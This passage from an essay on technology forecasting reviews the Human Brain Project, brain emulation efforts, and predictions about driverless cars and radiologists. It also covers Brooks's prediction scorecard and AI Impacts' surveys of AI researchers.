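The best-known forecast based on simulating a brain came from Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. In July 2009 he told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that he would simulate the human brain in a computer. "We can do it within 10 years," he said, according to *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019). If it worked, he said, he would send a hologram to speak at the conference. In the talk, *Supercomputing the brain's secrets*, he cited four years of work on a small part of a rodent's brain as proof of concept.

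Many of Markram's colleagues didn't believe him. Waldrop's *$1.3B 'Brain in a Box' Project Faces Skepticism* reports that one neuroscientist called his plans "crap" when he presented them to a meeting of the Swiss Academy of Sciences in Bern. The European Commission nevertheless chose his Human Brain Project in 2013 as one of two giant research programmes, with a promised budget of €1 billion over ten years. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that Markram, four years after his TED talk, again said the project could simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade.

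The project's official aims were safer. Its closing report, *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, quotes the 2012 goal of laying the technical foundations for computer-based brain research and encouraging progress on understanding the brain, treating its diseases and building brain-like computers. The project could hardly fail to meet that goal, which included no promise to simulate a whole brain. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist who was not involved, doubts that the project would have won its funding without the "ridiculously ambitious" version.

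In 2014 Markram and the two other members of the executive committee cut a large part of the Human Brain Project's research on cognition, and a network of 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists signed an open letter criticising the project's management and scientific direction. *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* (Theil, 2015) reports that the letter soon had over 800 signatures. An independent committee told the project to state its goals more clearly and bring back the cognitive research. In February 2015 the board voted to replace the three-person executive committee with a larger group.

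The project ended in September 2023 without having simulated a human brain. It had received €607 million, €406 million of it from the EU, and had employed about 500 scientists. It produced an atlas with detailed maps of about 200 brain regions, including six previously unknown regions in the prefrontal cortex, and a model of part of the hippocampus with about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. It also built EBRAINS, a shared platform of data and simulation tools. When the project ended, doctors at 11 French hospitals were running a trial with 356 patients to test whether personalised computer models could help surgeons find the source of epileptic seizures.

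Scientific American found members of the project divided over whether this was a good return. Yves Frégnac, who worked on it, said he saw only "bits of the brain", while others thought the tools and collaborations would last. Markram's ten-year forecast ran out in 2019 if counted from his TED talk, or in 2023 if counted from the project's launch. The simulation was nowhere near complete on either date. Markram has accepted some of the blame for people's expectations, telling National Geographic for *Will we ever simulate the brain* that the TED lecture is part of the reason people think he wants to build a magical model that will eventually speak.

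None of this delayed AI. The ten years after the TED talk included the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, the defeat of the world's best Go players and the first large language models, none of which depended on a detailed simulation of a brain.

### How far brain simulation has come

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation, which matches a brain's outputs by any means, from emulation, which matches them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make one up, because the diary doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct the writer's brain.

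An emulation needs a map of the brain's wiring (a connectome), recordings of how its neurons behave, and a model that fits both. The table shows where this work stands for the five animals that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed, and includes some newer results.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded at once | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | About 300 | Complete, in several animals | About half the neurons | Crawling and simple responses in a virtual body |
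| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking under way | About 80% of the brain | Particular circuits, such as eye control |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete, in both sexes | Tens of thousands of neurons | Whole-brain models that predict some feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million neurons | Large parts of the cortex, with estimated wiring |
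| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, mostly unchecked | Tiny samples from patients | Very simplified tests at full scale |

The worm shows why a wiring map is not enough to emulate a brain. Researchers published the worm's wiring in 1986, and forty years later nobody has emulated the animal. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, reproduced basic crawling but not the worm's ability to learn or to follow smells and temperatures. A map shows which neurons connect but not how strongly they affect one another. The worm also uses hundreds of chemical messengers that can act outside the mapped connections. One team stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured the effects on other neurons, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those the wiring suggested.

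In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems attracted wide attention by connecting a model of a fly's brain to a virtual body. Its video showed the fly walking to food, stopping to clean its antennae and then eating. Eon's own explanation, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest than the publicity. The brain model has about 140,000 simplified neurons and 50 million connections from a real fly's wiring, but it hardly learns and has no hunger or other internal states. The team set by hand how strongly certain neurons would affect the body. A separate controller, trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs. Eon called the fly's vision "decorative" because it had so little effect on behaviour.

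Two weeks later another group tested how much such a video proves. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the researchers used a neural network based on a worm's wiring to move a virtual fly's body successfully. A worm has no legs, so its wiring can't contain instructions for walking on six legs. If training can produce lifelike movement from the wrong animal's wiring, such movement is poor evidence that a model's wiring is correct.

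Eon also plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, or by early 2028, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. But nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole mouse brain. The mapping alone would take about five years and cost $100 million, according to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a January 2026 essay that is optimistic about emulation. Eon could use an estimated map instead, but then it would not be copying a real mouse brain's wiring as it did the fly's.

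A large simulation may be possible well before an accurate one. In late 2025 an American and Japanese team ran a model of the mouse cortex with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses on the supercomputer Fugaku, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*. The team built it from databases of cell types and typical connections, not from one animal's wiring. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) concludes that the main obstacle is a shortage of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms. Markram's forecast had the same weakness, since faster computers could not supply the missing measurements.

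The data are improving, partly thanks to AI. So far, AI has probably contributed more to copying brains than it has recently gained from it. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a map of the mouse brain would take up to 17 years, and that having people correct the computer's tracing of the neurons would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. The $100 million estimate depends largely on Google software that does much of the correcting and on new ways of enlarging and colouring brain tissue. In September 2026, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*, researchers published the wiring of all 166,000 neurons in a male fly's brain and nerve cord.

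Recording a living brain is harder to speed up than imaging a dead one, which can be preserved while researchers slice and photograph it. A living brain has to be measured while it is active, and no one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a new plan to train a model of the human brain on data collected over five years, and notes doubts about whether it is feasible or useful. Asimov Press expects the first human brain on a computer "likely in the next few decades". This forecast is vague, but it allows time for the measurements, which Markram's did not.

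### Why the brain might be the right model

The brain is the only known example of human-level intelligence, so an accurate enough copy should work even if nobody discovers the principles behind it. Nobody could promise that another approach would work before it succeeded. Yudkowsky rejects dates for AGI estimated from the brain, but he relies on part of this argument too. He is confident that AGI will arrive eventually because brains show that the problem has a solution.

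But an example shows that something is possible without showing the easiest way to do it or when anyone will manage it. Birds were around for all of human history, but they didn't help anyone predict an aeroplane in 1903. They were still useful as a standard of comparison. In a later letter to Chanute, Wright saw little hope of a large gain in efficiency, but said he would change his mind if someone could prove that birds were much more efficient.

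The brain needs far less power than current AI and far less text to learn from. Carlos Ribeiro, a neuroscientist who worked on the new fly map, thinks the fly's nervous system could suggest principles for more efficient AI, because it does sophisticated things with few neurons and little energy.

One reply is that the comparison ignores evolution. A baby's brain starts with a structure that hundreds of millions of years of selection have shaped, while a network starts with random weights. This weakens the claim that people learn from almost nothing, but it also gives engineers a reason to study the brain. The genome is so compact that some of what people inherit must be a recipe for growing a brain that learns well. AI researchers would like that recipe, but a connectome doesn't contain it. A connectome shows the wiring at one moment, after the learning has happened, and most brain models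 still leave out how the connections change.

Efficiency may also matter less to a company than to an animal. A developer who can buy more electricity and collect more text doesn't need a system that learns as efficiently as a child. The brain's methods become more valuable when data or power is scarce, or in robots and other machines that must learn from few examples.

### Why engineers might do better without it

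Evolution worked under restrictions that don't apply to engineers. A human brain has to grow from a single cell, run on food, fit through the birth canal and repair itself while running. Evolution also couldn't start again with a new design, because each generation had to survive with the brain it had. Some features of the brain may therefore be solutions to problems that computers don't have.

Yudkowsky goes further and argues that a mind as capable as a human one could run on less computation than a brain uses. His first reason is that neurons are slow. A neuron can usually fire at most about 200 times a second, so anything a person does in half a second takes at most about 100 steps in a row. The brain makes up for this by using billions of neurons at once, whereas a chip can perform around a billion steps in a row every second.

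The difference matters because one fast processor can imitate many slow ones working in parallel more easily than they can imitate it. Suppose a job takes 1,000 separate additions. One processor that does 1,000 additions a second can finish in a second, and so can 1,000 processors that each do one a second. But if each addition needs the result of the one before, the fast processor still takes one second, while the slow ones take 1,000 seconds because only one can work at a time. Someone building a word processor from parts that slow might need a billion of them, and much of the work would go into avoiding the wait. Yudkowsky thinks the brain has the same problem. He adds that exact hardware can imitate noisy hardware with little extra computation, while doing exact arithmetic with noisy neurons takes many more parts.

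His other reason is that evolution rarely comes close to perfect efficiency, especially in something as recent as general intelligence. Neurons have to pump ions across their membranes after every pulse, and by his estimate the brain uses about half a million times as much energy for its computation as physics requires.

These arguments make a more efficient mind plausible, but they don't show that anyone knows how to build one. The energy figure describes the brain's hardware, and wasteful hardware can still run an efficient method. Chips also use far more energy than the physical minimum. If a brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second, as Cotra assumed, it uses much less power than chips that match that speed. The argument from speed is stronger, but the possible reduction in computation depends on the task. Recognising a face may suit many units working at once, and engineers ended up with a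 similar arrangement. GPT-3 passes each word through 96 layers, close to the brain's hundred steps, and does a huge number of calculations in parallel within each layer. Planning and mathematics involve longer chains of steps, so a fast chip may have an advantage there.

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, a sceptic suggests that general intelligence might need even more computing power than a simple estimate of the brain's, because a computer might have to simulate every chemical signal. Yudkowsky answers that copying a particular person could require this, but that it would be strange if every signal were essential to intelligence. The sceptic's suggestion is harder to defend now that language models can converse, write programs and solve mathematical problems without simulating any brain chemistry.

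Sutton gave a more historical reason to stop copying in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. AI researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but as computers got cheaper, general methods that could use more computation overtook those programs. In chess, programs that relied on massive search beat those that tried to reason like experts. Something similar happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in methods for searching and learning, and let the machine find the complicated details itself.

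Computer vision has since provided a good test, because convolutional networks have small local detectors built in, arranged like those in the visual cortex. In 2020 a team at Google applied a transformer, which has much less built-in knowledge of images, to the same tasks. It did worse than convolutional networks after training on about a million images, but better after training on hundreds of millions. The structure borrowed from the cortex had made up for having less data. But in 2022 another team updated the convolutional network with newer design and training methods, and it caught up.

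Sutton's lesson also leaves room for copying how the brain learns. He was warning against building in what people know about subjects like chess or language, whereas a learning rule is a way of acquiring knowledge. Researchers took the idea for neural networks from neurons and the idea for reinforcement learning from animal behaviour, and both are general methods that improve with more computation. If neuroscientists worked out how the brain learns so much from so little data, an AI developer could use the rule in a very large network without copying anything else from the brain.

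## Driverless cars and radiologists

Forecasts about a single job are easier to check than forecasts of human-level AI. Two of the best known concern drivers and radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. In both jobs, AI did impressive things years before it had much effect on employment. Driverless cars were late mainly because they could not yet drive reliably enough, whereas hospitals kept hiring radiologists even after AI could read some scans very well.

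### From desert races to city streets

The US defence research agency, DARPA, made driverless cars look possible with a series of races. In March 2004 it offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself across about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert, but none of the 15 starters reached eight miles. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a similar course. In the 2007 Urban Challenge, six cars completed about 60 miles on the streets of a disused air base, obeying traffic rules among other moving vehicles.

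Google hired some of the engineers and began testing on public roads. In September 2012, at the signing of a California law on driverless cars, its co-founder Sergey Brin said "you can count on one hand the number of years" before ordinary people can experience driverless cars (eTeknix, *Robot Cars Will Fill the Roads Within 5 Years Says Google Co-Founder*). *California governor signs driverless cars bill* (Chea, 2012) reported from the same event that Brin expected the cars to be commercially available within a decade.

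The first deadline fell in 2017. By then Google's project had become Waymo, and some people in the Phoenix area could ride in its cars, but with an employee at the wheel. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public there in October 2020. Brin's first forecast was therefore about three years too early, and his second was right if a taxi service in a few suburbs counts as commercial availability.

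Before the law was signed, the project's leaders told a reporter for GBH (2012) that their cars could not guess what a pedestrian was about to do and had difficulty with temporary road signs and snow. Even so, one of those leaders, Chris Urmson, suggested in 2015 that people might be able to buy a driverless car in four years. Fortune (2015) noted that most car executives expected it to take a decade or more. The executives were closer, since nobody can yet buy a car that drives itself wherever the owner wants to go.

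Urmson made a much better forecast in 2019, after leaving Google. Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?* quotes him predicting a few hundred or a few thousand driverless vehicles within five years, driverless cars in a handful of cities within five to ten years, and driverless cars everywhere in 30 to 50 years. The first two predictions have come true. He had learned to forecast a small service separately from a change in how everybody travels.

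Car and technology executives made many similar promises in 2017. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) lists 20 of them in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he counts none of those as having come true, even late. He chose the list and applies a strict standard, but the record is still remarkably poor for people who were spending billions of dollars on the technology.

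### Musk's yearly promises

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, has repeated his forecast for driverless cars more often than anyone else. In 2016 he promised that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017. According to CleanTechnica's *Honest Thinking* (2025), he said in February 2018 that the drive would take place in "six months at the outside", and later moved the date to 2019.

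In 2019 Elon Musk was "certain" that Tesla's cars would be able to complete whole journeys without intervention that year, and said this was "not a question mark", as Safe Home Alabama's *Elon Musk Doubled Down on a Bold Claim He Made* reports. If "certain" means 100%, that failed forecast gets the worst possible Brier score. That April he also promised a million robotaxis in 2020, according to *Elon Musk promises fleet of 1 million Tesla ‘robotaxis’ in 2020*. By the end of 2024, Musk had forecast full self-driving for the following year eleven years in a row, by Brooks's (2025) count.

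Tesla finally opened a small taxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. A month later Musk said the service would probably reach half the US population by the end of the year, according to CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* (2026). When the year ended, the cars were still driving themselves only in Austin, with a Tesla employee in each one. Diario Libre's *Algunos robotaxis de Tesla operan finalmente sin supervisión humana, anuncia Elon Musk* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a few cars began carrying passengers without an employee.

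Musk's forecast was wrong about the cars' ability as well as their adoption. He often warned that regulators might hold Tesla back in some places, but Texas had allowed driverless cars since 2017. Tesla still took more than eight years to run its first rides there without a supervisor in the car, because the cars were not good enough.

Driverless cars have made real progress since then. In June 2026 Tesla had about 50 robotaxis in Austin and Waymo had more than 250, according to Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026). In December Tesla enlarged its Austin zone to 690 square miles, according to Teslarati's *Tesla expands Austin Robotaxi geofence to include major suburbs* (2026). Tesla now says owners may be able to let their own cars drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027. UA.News' *Tesla names Q2 2027 timeline for unsupervised FSD in US* reports that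 this would apply only inside Tesla's robotaxi zones, which is much less than Musk promised in 2019.

### Driverless service in 2026

Waymo was operating in 15 US cities at the end of October 2026, up from five at the end of 2025. Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, three times as many as the year before, and plans to open in London and Tokyo. Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) reports that it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. Its cars there drive nearly half their miles without a passenger.

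These numbers are large for a new service but tiny compared with the almost 9 billion miles Americans drive each day. Even if each of Waymo's rides in 2025 had been ten miles long, the year's total would equal about 24 minutes of American driving. The service also loses money. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the division of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that includes Waymo took in $372 million and lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, although those figures include other businesses.

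The safety record varies by company. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same areas, and found that the driverless cars had about 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries. Waymo was studying its own product, but the difference is large. However, its cars have mostly driven on city streets, and in May 2026 the company stopped using freeways after several safety incidents.

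Tesla's early record was much worse. Origo's *Mutatjuk, miért veszélyesek az önvezető autók!* (2026) counts nine crashes in about 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, with an employee in every car. Human drivers crash about once every 200,000 miles, counting minor accidents, so they would have had two or three crashes over the same distance. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, but some of Tesla's crashes were very slight, and a company reports bumps that a private driver might never mention.

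### Why the last part of driving took so long

A demonstration shows that a car can handle common situations, but safety depends on the rare ones. To match a person who crashes once in 200,000 miles, a car would have to complete the Urban Challenge course more than 3,000 times with only one crash. If it handles ordinary traffic perfectly but meets something unusual every 1,000 miles, it will face 200 unusual situations over that distance and can get only one wrong. Its developers may never have seen many of these situations.

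On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request to a remote worker for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests came in faster than workers could answer them, and stationary cars blocked intersections.

Brooks points out that Waymo's cars still depend on people. Remote workers give advice when a car is stuck, and gig workers earn around $20 for jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open. Waymo does not publish how often its cars need help. A taxi driver does this work, which people don't think of as part of driving, and a company that removes the driver has to pay someone else to do it.

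Law can't explain most of the delay in driverless cars in the 2010s. Nevada approved rules for testing them in February 2012 and California passed a law on driverless cars that September, years before anybody had a car that could drive reliably without a person. Liability was still a worry from the start. California's law made a car's "operator" responsible for it even from somewhere else, so a Stanford lecturer told GBH that a drunk person on a bar stool could in principle get a ticket for drunk driving. Carmakers worried that they would be liable for cars that others had converted.

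Public trust mattered more once services opened. Cruise, owned by General Motors, was the first company with a regular driverless service in the centre of a major American city. But in 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, and Cruise was not open about what had happened. General Motors suspended the service that year and closed it in December 2024.

### Hinton on radiologists

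At a 2016 conference in Toronto, Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, according to MRIquestions, which gives the fullest version of his remarks. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, because it would get much more experience. He then added a hedge that people usually omit: "It might be ten years but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

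The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, separates the prediction that deep learning would do better than radiologists from the advice to stop training them. The advice depends on the further assumption that hospitals would need fewer radiologists once AI could outperform them.

The five-year prediction failed even for the narrow task of reading scans. In 2020 Google researchers reported a system that beat six radiologists at reading mammograms in a test. But a 2021 *BMJ* review of 36 AI systems for breast screening found that 34 were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than two or more radiologists deciding together.

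The ten-year deadline passed in November 2026, and the result is less clear. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, screening with AI found 29% more breast cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists, and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. The AI picked out the scans that needed two readers and marked suspicious areas, but radiologists still made the decisions. The trial therefore shows that AI improves screening, but not that it should screen alone. Hinton didn't say what "better" meant or how many kinds of scan it had to cover.

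The advice turned out badly. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff in Rochester, Minnesota, has grown 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business (*NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*). The average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A medical graduate who began radiology training in 2016 would have qualified in about 2021, just as the first deadline passed, and entered a very good job market.

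The Mayo Clinic is only one large employer, and high pay partly reflects how few radiologists the United States trains. The American College of Radiology expects the number of radiologists to rise by 26% over 30 years, less than 1% a year. These figures show that hospitals want more radiologists than they can easily get, but not how well AI reads scans.

Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects AI and radiologists to work together, with AI making them "a whole lot more efficient", as The Decoder quotes him. His explanation is consistent with his prediction, which he had justified by experience with images, but not with his advice about training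 or his comparison of radiologists to a coyote already over the edge of a cliff, which were about the whole profession.

### Why better tools did not remove the job

Besides looking at images, radiologists decide which scan a patient needs, compare the results with the patient's history, advise other doctors and carry out procedures such as biopsies. A Vancouver study published in 2013 found that they spent only about 36% of their time interpreting images.

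If AI halves that part of the work, each radiologist saves 18% of her time, and ten can do what took about twelve before. If the hospital's workload also grows by 22%, it needs the same number of radiologists as before. Some of that growth may come from doctors ordering more scans because they are faster and cheaper, and an ageing population needs more scans anyway.

One Mayo Clinic radiologist uses an AI tool that saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). That is a large gain on one task, but replacing her would take tools for every kind of image she sees, including images of conditions too rare to provide many training examples. Someone would also have to accept legal responsibility for mistakes, a problem a hospital avoids by keeping a doctor to sign each report.

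Waymo's passengers mostly want to get somewhere, so a car that drives well does most of a taxi driver's job, and it saves little money until the driver is gone. In radiology, employers benefit from AI while the radiologist is still working there.

### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks used to direct MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about driverless cars, robots, AI and spaceflight, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year. In his latest grading, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), from August, he graded seven more before their dates had arrived, leaving 19 open, nine about cars and seven about robots and AI. The table shows some of the most informative predictions.

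| Area | Prediction in 2018 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities no earlier than 2025 | Correct: Waymo had five at the end of 2025 |
| Cars | Driverless taxis that stop anywhere in part of a major city no earlier than 2032 | Waymo offered nearly this in San Francisco by the end of 2024 |
| Cars | Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities no earlier than 2028 | Brooks counts it as correct; Waymo had 15 cities in October 2026 |
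| Robots | Laboratory demonstration of a robot carrying a parcel from van to house no earlier than 2025 | Correct: Brooks has seen no plausible one |
| Robots | A robot that helps old people with several physical tasks no earlier than 2028 | Brooks counts it as correct, having seen no reliable demonstration of even one task |
| AI | The next big thing "beyond deep learning" between 2023 and 2027 | Large language models, in 2023 |
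| AI | A conversational agent with long-term context, in laboratories no earlier than 2023 and in use by 2025 | Brooks says he was too optimistic |

Brooks concludes that his predictions held up well and were, if anything, a little too optimistic. This seems right for robots, since he had hoped for faster progress on care for the elderly and still sees no sign of it.

His clearest miss on cars was being too pessimistic. Waymo's service in San Francisco came eight years before he thought possible. He puts it in a separate category, "hemming and hawing", because remote workers help the cars, which in his view means Waymo has not delivered what companies were promising in 2018. That is a reasonable point about the promises, but a passenger in a taxi with no driver would probably call it driverless.

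Brooks may also have judged the 50-city prediction too soon. In August he argued that Waymo would double from five cities to ten in 2026, and could not then grow fivefold in 2027. His figure was out of date within weeks. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) put the number at 14 on 2 September. From 15 cities, Waymo would need to grow by a factor of 3.3 to reach 50, slightly more than the threefold growth it had already achieved in 2026. Brooks is still likely to be right, because adding 35 cities in a year is much harder than adding ten.

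He correctly predicted when the next big thing would arrive, and that somebody would already have published the key idea, which turned out to be the transformer, published in 2017. But he had no idea that it would be language models. A year before he graded the prediction, he thought it might be systems combining neural networks with logical rules. Language models are also a product of deep learning, so they hardly count as something beyond it.

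Brooks's grade for conversational agents is also debatable. He says they lack lasting memory, but since 2025 ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's earlier conversations. Like Kurzweil, Brooks is grading his own forecasts, and his doubtful grades tend to favour the view that technology moves slowly.

The form of Brooks's predictions also makes them easier to get right. "No earlier than 2028" is correct whether the event comes in 2029, in 2090 or never. His predictions about driverless cars were still bold in 2018, when executives were promising the cars within three years, and he deserves credit for disagreeing publicly and giving dates. But his predictions are much better evidence that the optimists were wrong than that he knows when these things will happen.

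### Forecasting an ability and forecasting its effects

Brooks argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that people confuse several time scales. Excitement about a new research idea can spread in months, but the idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Wide use takes another twenty years or more, even for software, and changing the economy takes over fifty.

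Brooks attended a talk in 1987 about a car that drove itself on a motorway near Munich. The Urban Challenge took place in 2007, and the public could not take a taxi with nobody at the wheel until 2020. Anyone who concluded in 2007 that computers would learn to drive was right, but would have been wrong by decades to expect professional drivers to be out of work soon.

The same schedule would have been badly wrong for ChatGPT, which spread within weeks. Brooks could answer that trying a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a company around one. But even hardware sometimes spreads faster than he expects. He admits he did not foresee SpaceX increasing its Falcon 9 launches by 38% a year for eight years.

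The delay between AI becoming able to do a job and changing how that job is done probably depends on the work. It should be short where mistakes do little harm and are easy to catch, nobody needs a licence, and a company can add capacity by renting more computers. A programmer can test AI-written code before using it, whereas a driverless car has to handle each junction correctly the first time. The slow spread of driverless taxis is therefore weak evidence against forecasts that AI will soon transform programming, and stronger evidence against similar forecasts for surgery or plumbing.

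## Surveys of AI researchers since 2016

Hinton, Brooks and Musk gave only their own views, and all three are much better known than the average AI researcher. Since 2016, AI Impacts has run large surveys of less famous researchers, whose views had previously been collected mainly in small polls such as the 1972 one. The dates for some of their shorter-term forecasts have now passed, so we can check them.

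### Four surveys

AI Impacts sends its surveys to people who published at leading AI conferences in the previous year. In 2016 and 2022 it chose authors from NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 and 2024 it also included three more conferences and a journal. The numbers of respondents below come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The last two columns give the year when the averaged forecast reaches 50%.

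| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | Late 2130s |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 (first published as 2059) | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

Response rates this low could badly bias the results if people who expect AI soon are more willing to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes several precautions. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts offered each respondent $50 after a pilot showed that payment brought many more replies. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it.

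The known differences between people who answered and people who didn't are small, but one of them probably makes the forecasts later than they would be if everyone had answered. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 16% less likely than average to take part in 2023, and those who took part expected machines to be able to do every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did.

The 2024 survey may have a more serious gap. Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks it heard from too few people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences. Those employees often see new systems months before other researchers do.

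### "By what year?" and "How likely by then?"

Researchers who are asked how likely an event is by a given date usually make later forecasts than those who are asked for the date itself. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in 2023, the averaged forecast gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving within 34 years among researchers asked for probabilities, and within 17 years among those asked for dates.

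This disagreement changed little between 2016 and 2023. In 2016, the median researcher asked for a date gave a 50% chance within 40 years, while the median researcher asked for a probability gave only a 30% chance within 40 years. By 2023, according to Adamczewski's figures, the median date had moved up to 20 years away, but researchers asked for a probability still gave only a 30% chance within 20 years.

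Nobody knows which of the two wordings gives better forecasts, so AI Impacts weights them equally. People asked for the year by which an event has a 50% chance of happening may not consider whether they believe it is that likely, while people asked for the event's probability by each year on a list may feel they should give low numbers for the early ones.

The effect is less consistent for narrower tasks. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked ten of them and found that asking for probabilities rather than years gave later forecasts for five, earlier ones for two and the same for three. For one of the five, writing a song good enough for the top forty, researchers asked for a year gave a 50% chance within ten years, while those asked for a probability gave 27.5%.

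### Every task and every occupation

The difference between tasks and occupations is much larger. In all four surveys, researchers expected machines to be able to do every task more than fifty years before they could do every occupation. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asks whether researchers really think AI could outperform people at everything, including AI research, and the world would then carry on as normal for several generations.

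Probably few researchers believe both of the conflicting dates for tasks and occupations. AI Impacts divides its respondents between questions. In its 2023 survey, 1,714 people answered about tasks and 774 about occupations, so most or all of them gave only one of the two dates. But the groups were random samples of the same researchers, so at least one of the dates is a poor guide to what researchers would think after careful thought.

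The questions differ in several ways besides the definition. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about real jobs may remind people of difficulties they overlook when asked about "every task". Some respondents may also have thought of physical work only if the question mentioned occupations. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

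Computing and mathematics was the most common category among the jobs they named, with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. Many AI researchers apparently thought that work like their own would be among the last machines could take over.

### The jump between 2022 and 2023

Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task barely moved, from 2061 to 2060. The wait was shorter mainly because six years had passed, and the average researcher seems to have seen nothing in that time to change the forecast. Fourteen months later, the forecast had moved up to 2047.

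OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys, which is the obvious explanation for the change. Surveying more conferences doesn't explain it, because the 2023 respondents from NeurIPS and ICML gave much the same answers as the rest. Wording doesn't explain it either. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives a combined wait of 37 years, longer than even the 34 years from the more cautious half of the 2023 respondents.

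However, researchers changed their forecasts for human-level AI much more than their forecasts for the particular abilities that might lead to it. AI Impacts asked about 32 narrow tasks in both years, and on average the expected date moved only one year closer. For 11 of the tasks, it moved further away.

That could be reasonable. A chatbot that can discuss almost anything makes general intelligence look closer while giving little evidence about when a robot will fold laundry. But it could also mean that answers about the distant future are vague impressions, which a single impressive product can shift by a decade. The dates for occupations support the second explanation, because they moved more than twenty years later between 2016 and 2022, while AI was improving, and then 48 years earlier in little more than a year.

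By December 2024, the forecast date for AI that could do every task had moved earlier again, by five years, to 2042. The expected wait had fallen from 45 years to 18 in a little over eight years. The date moved 19 years earlier over that period, whereas it would have moved a year later every year if human-level AI were always the same distance away, as people have long complained.

### Milestones that have fallen due

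No one can yet score the forecasts for 2042 or 2047, but the 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower milestones, which Levermore graded in February 2023. AI Impacts had defined a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it in less than a year. Levermore therefore counted a task as feasible by February 2022, about five and a half years after the survey, if there had been a public success by February 2023.

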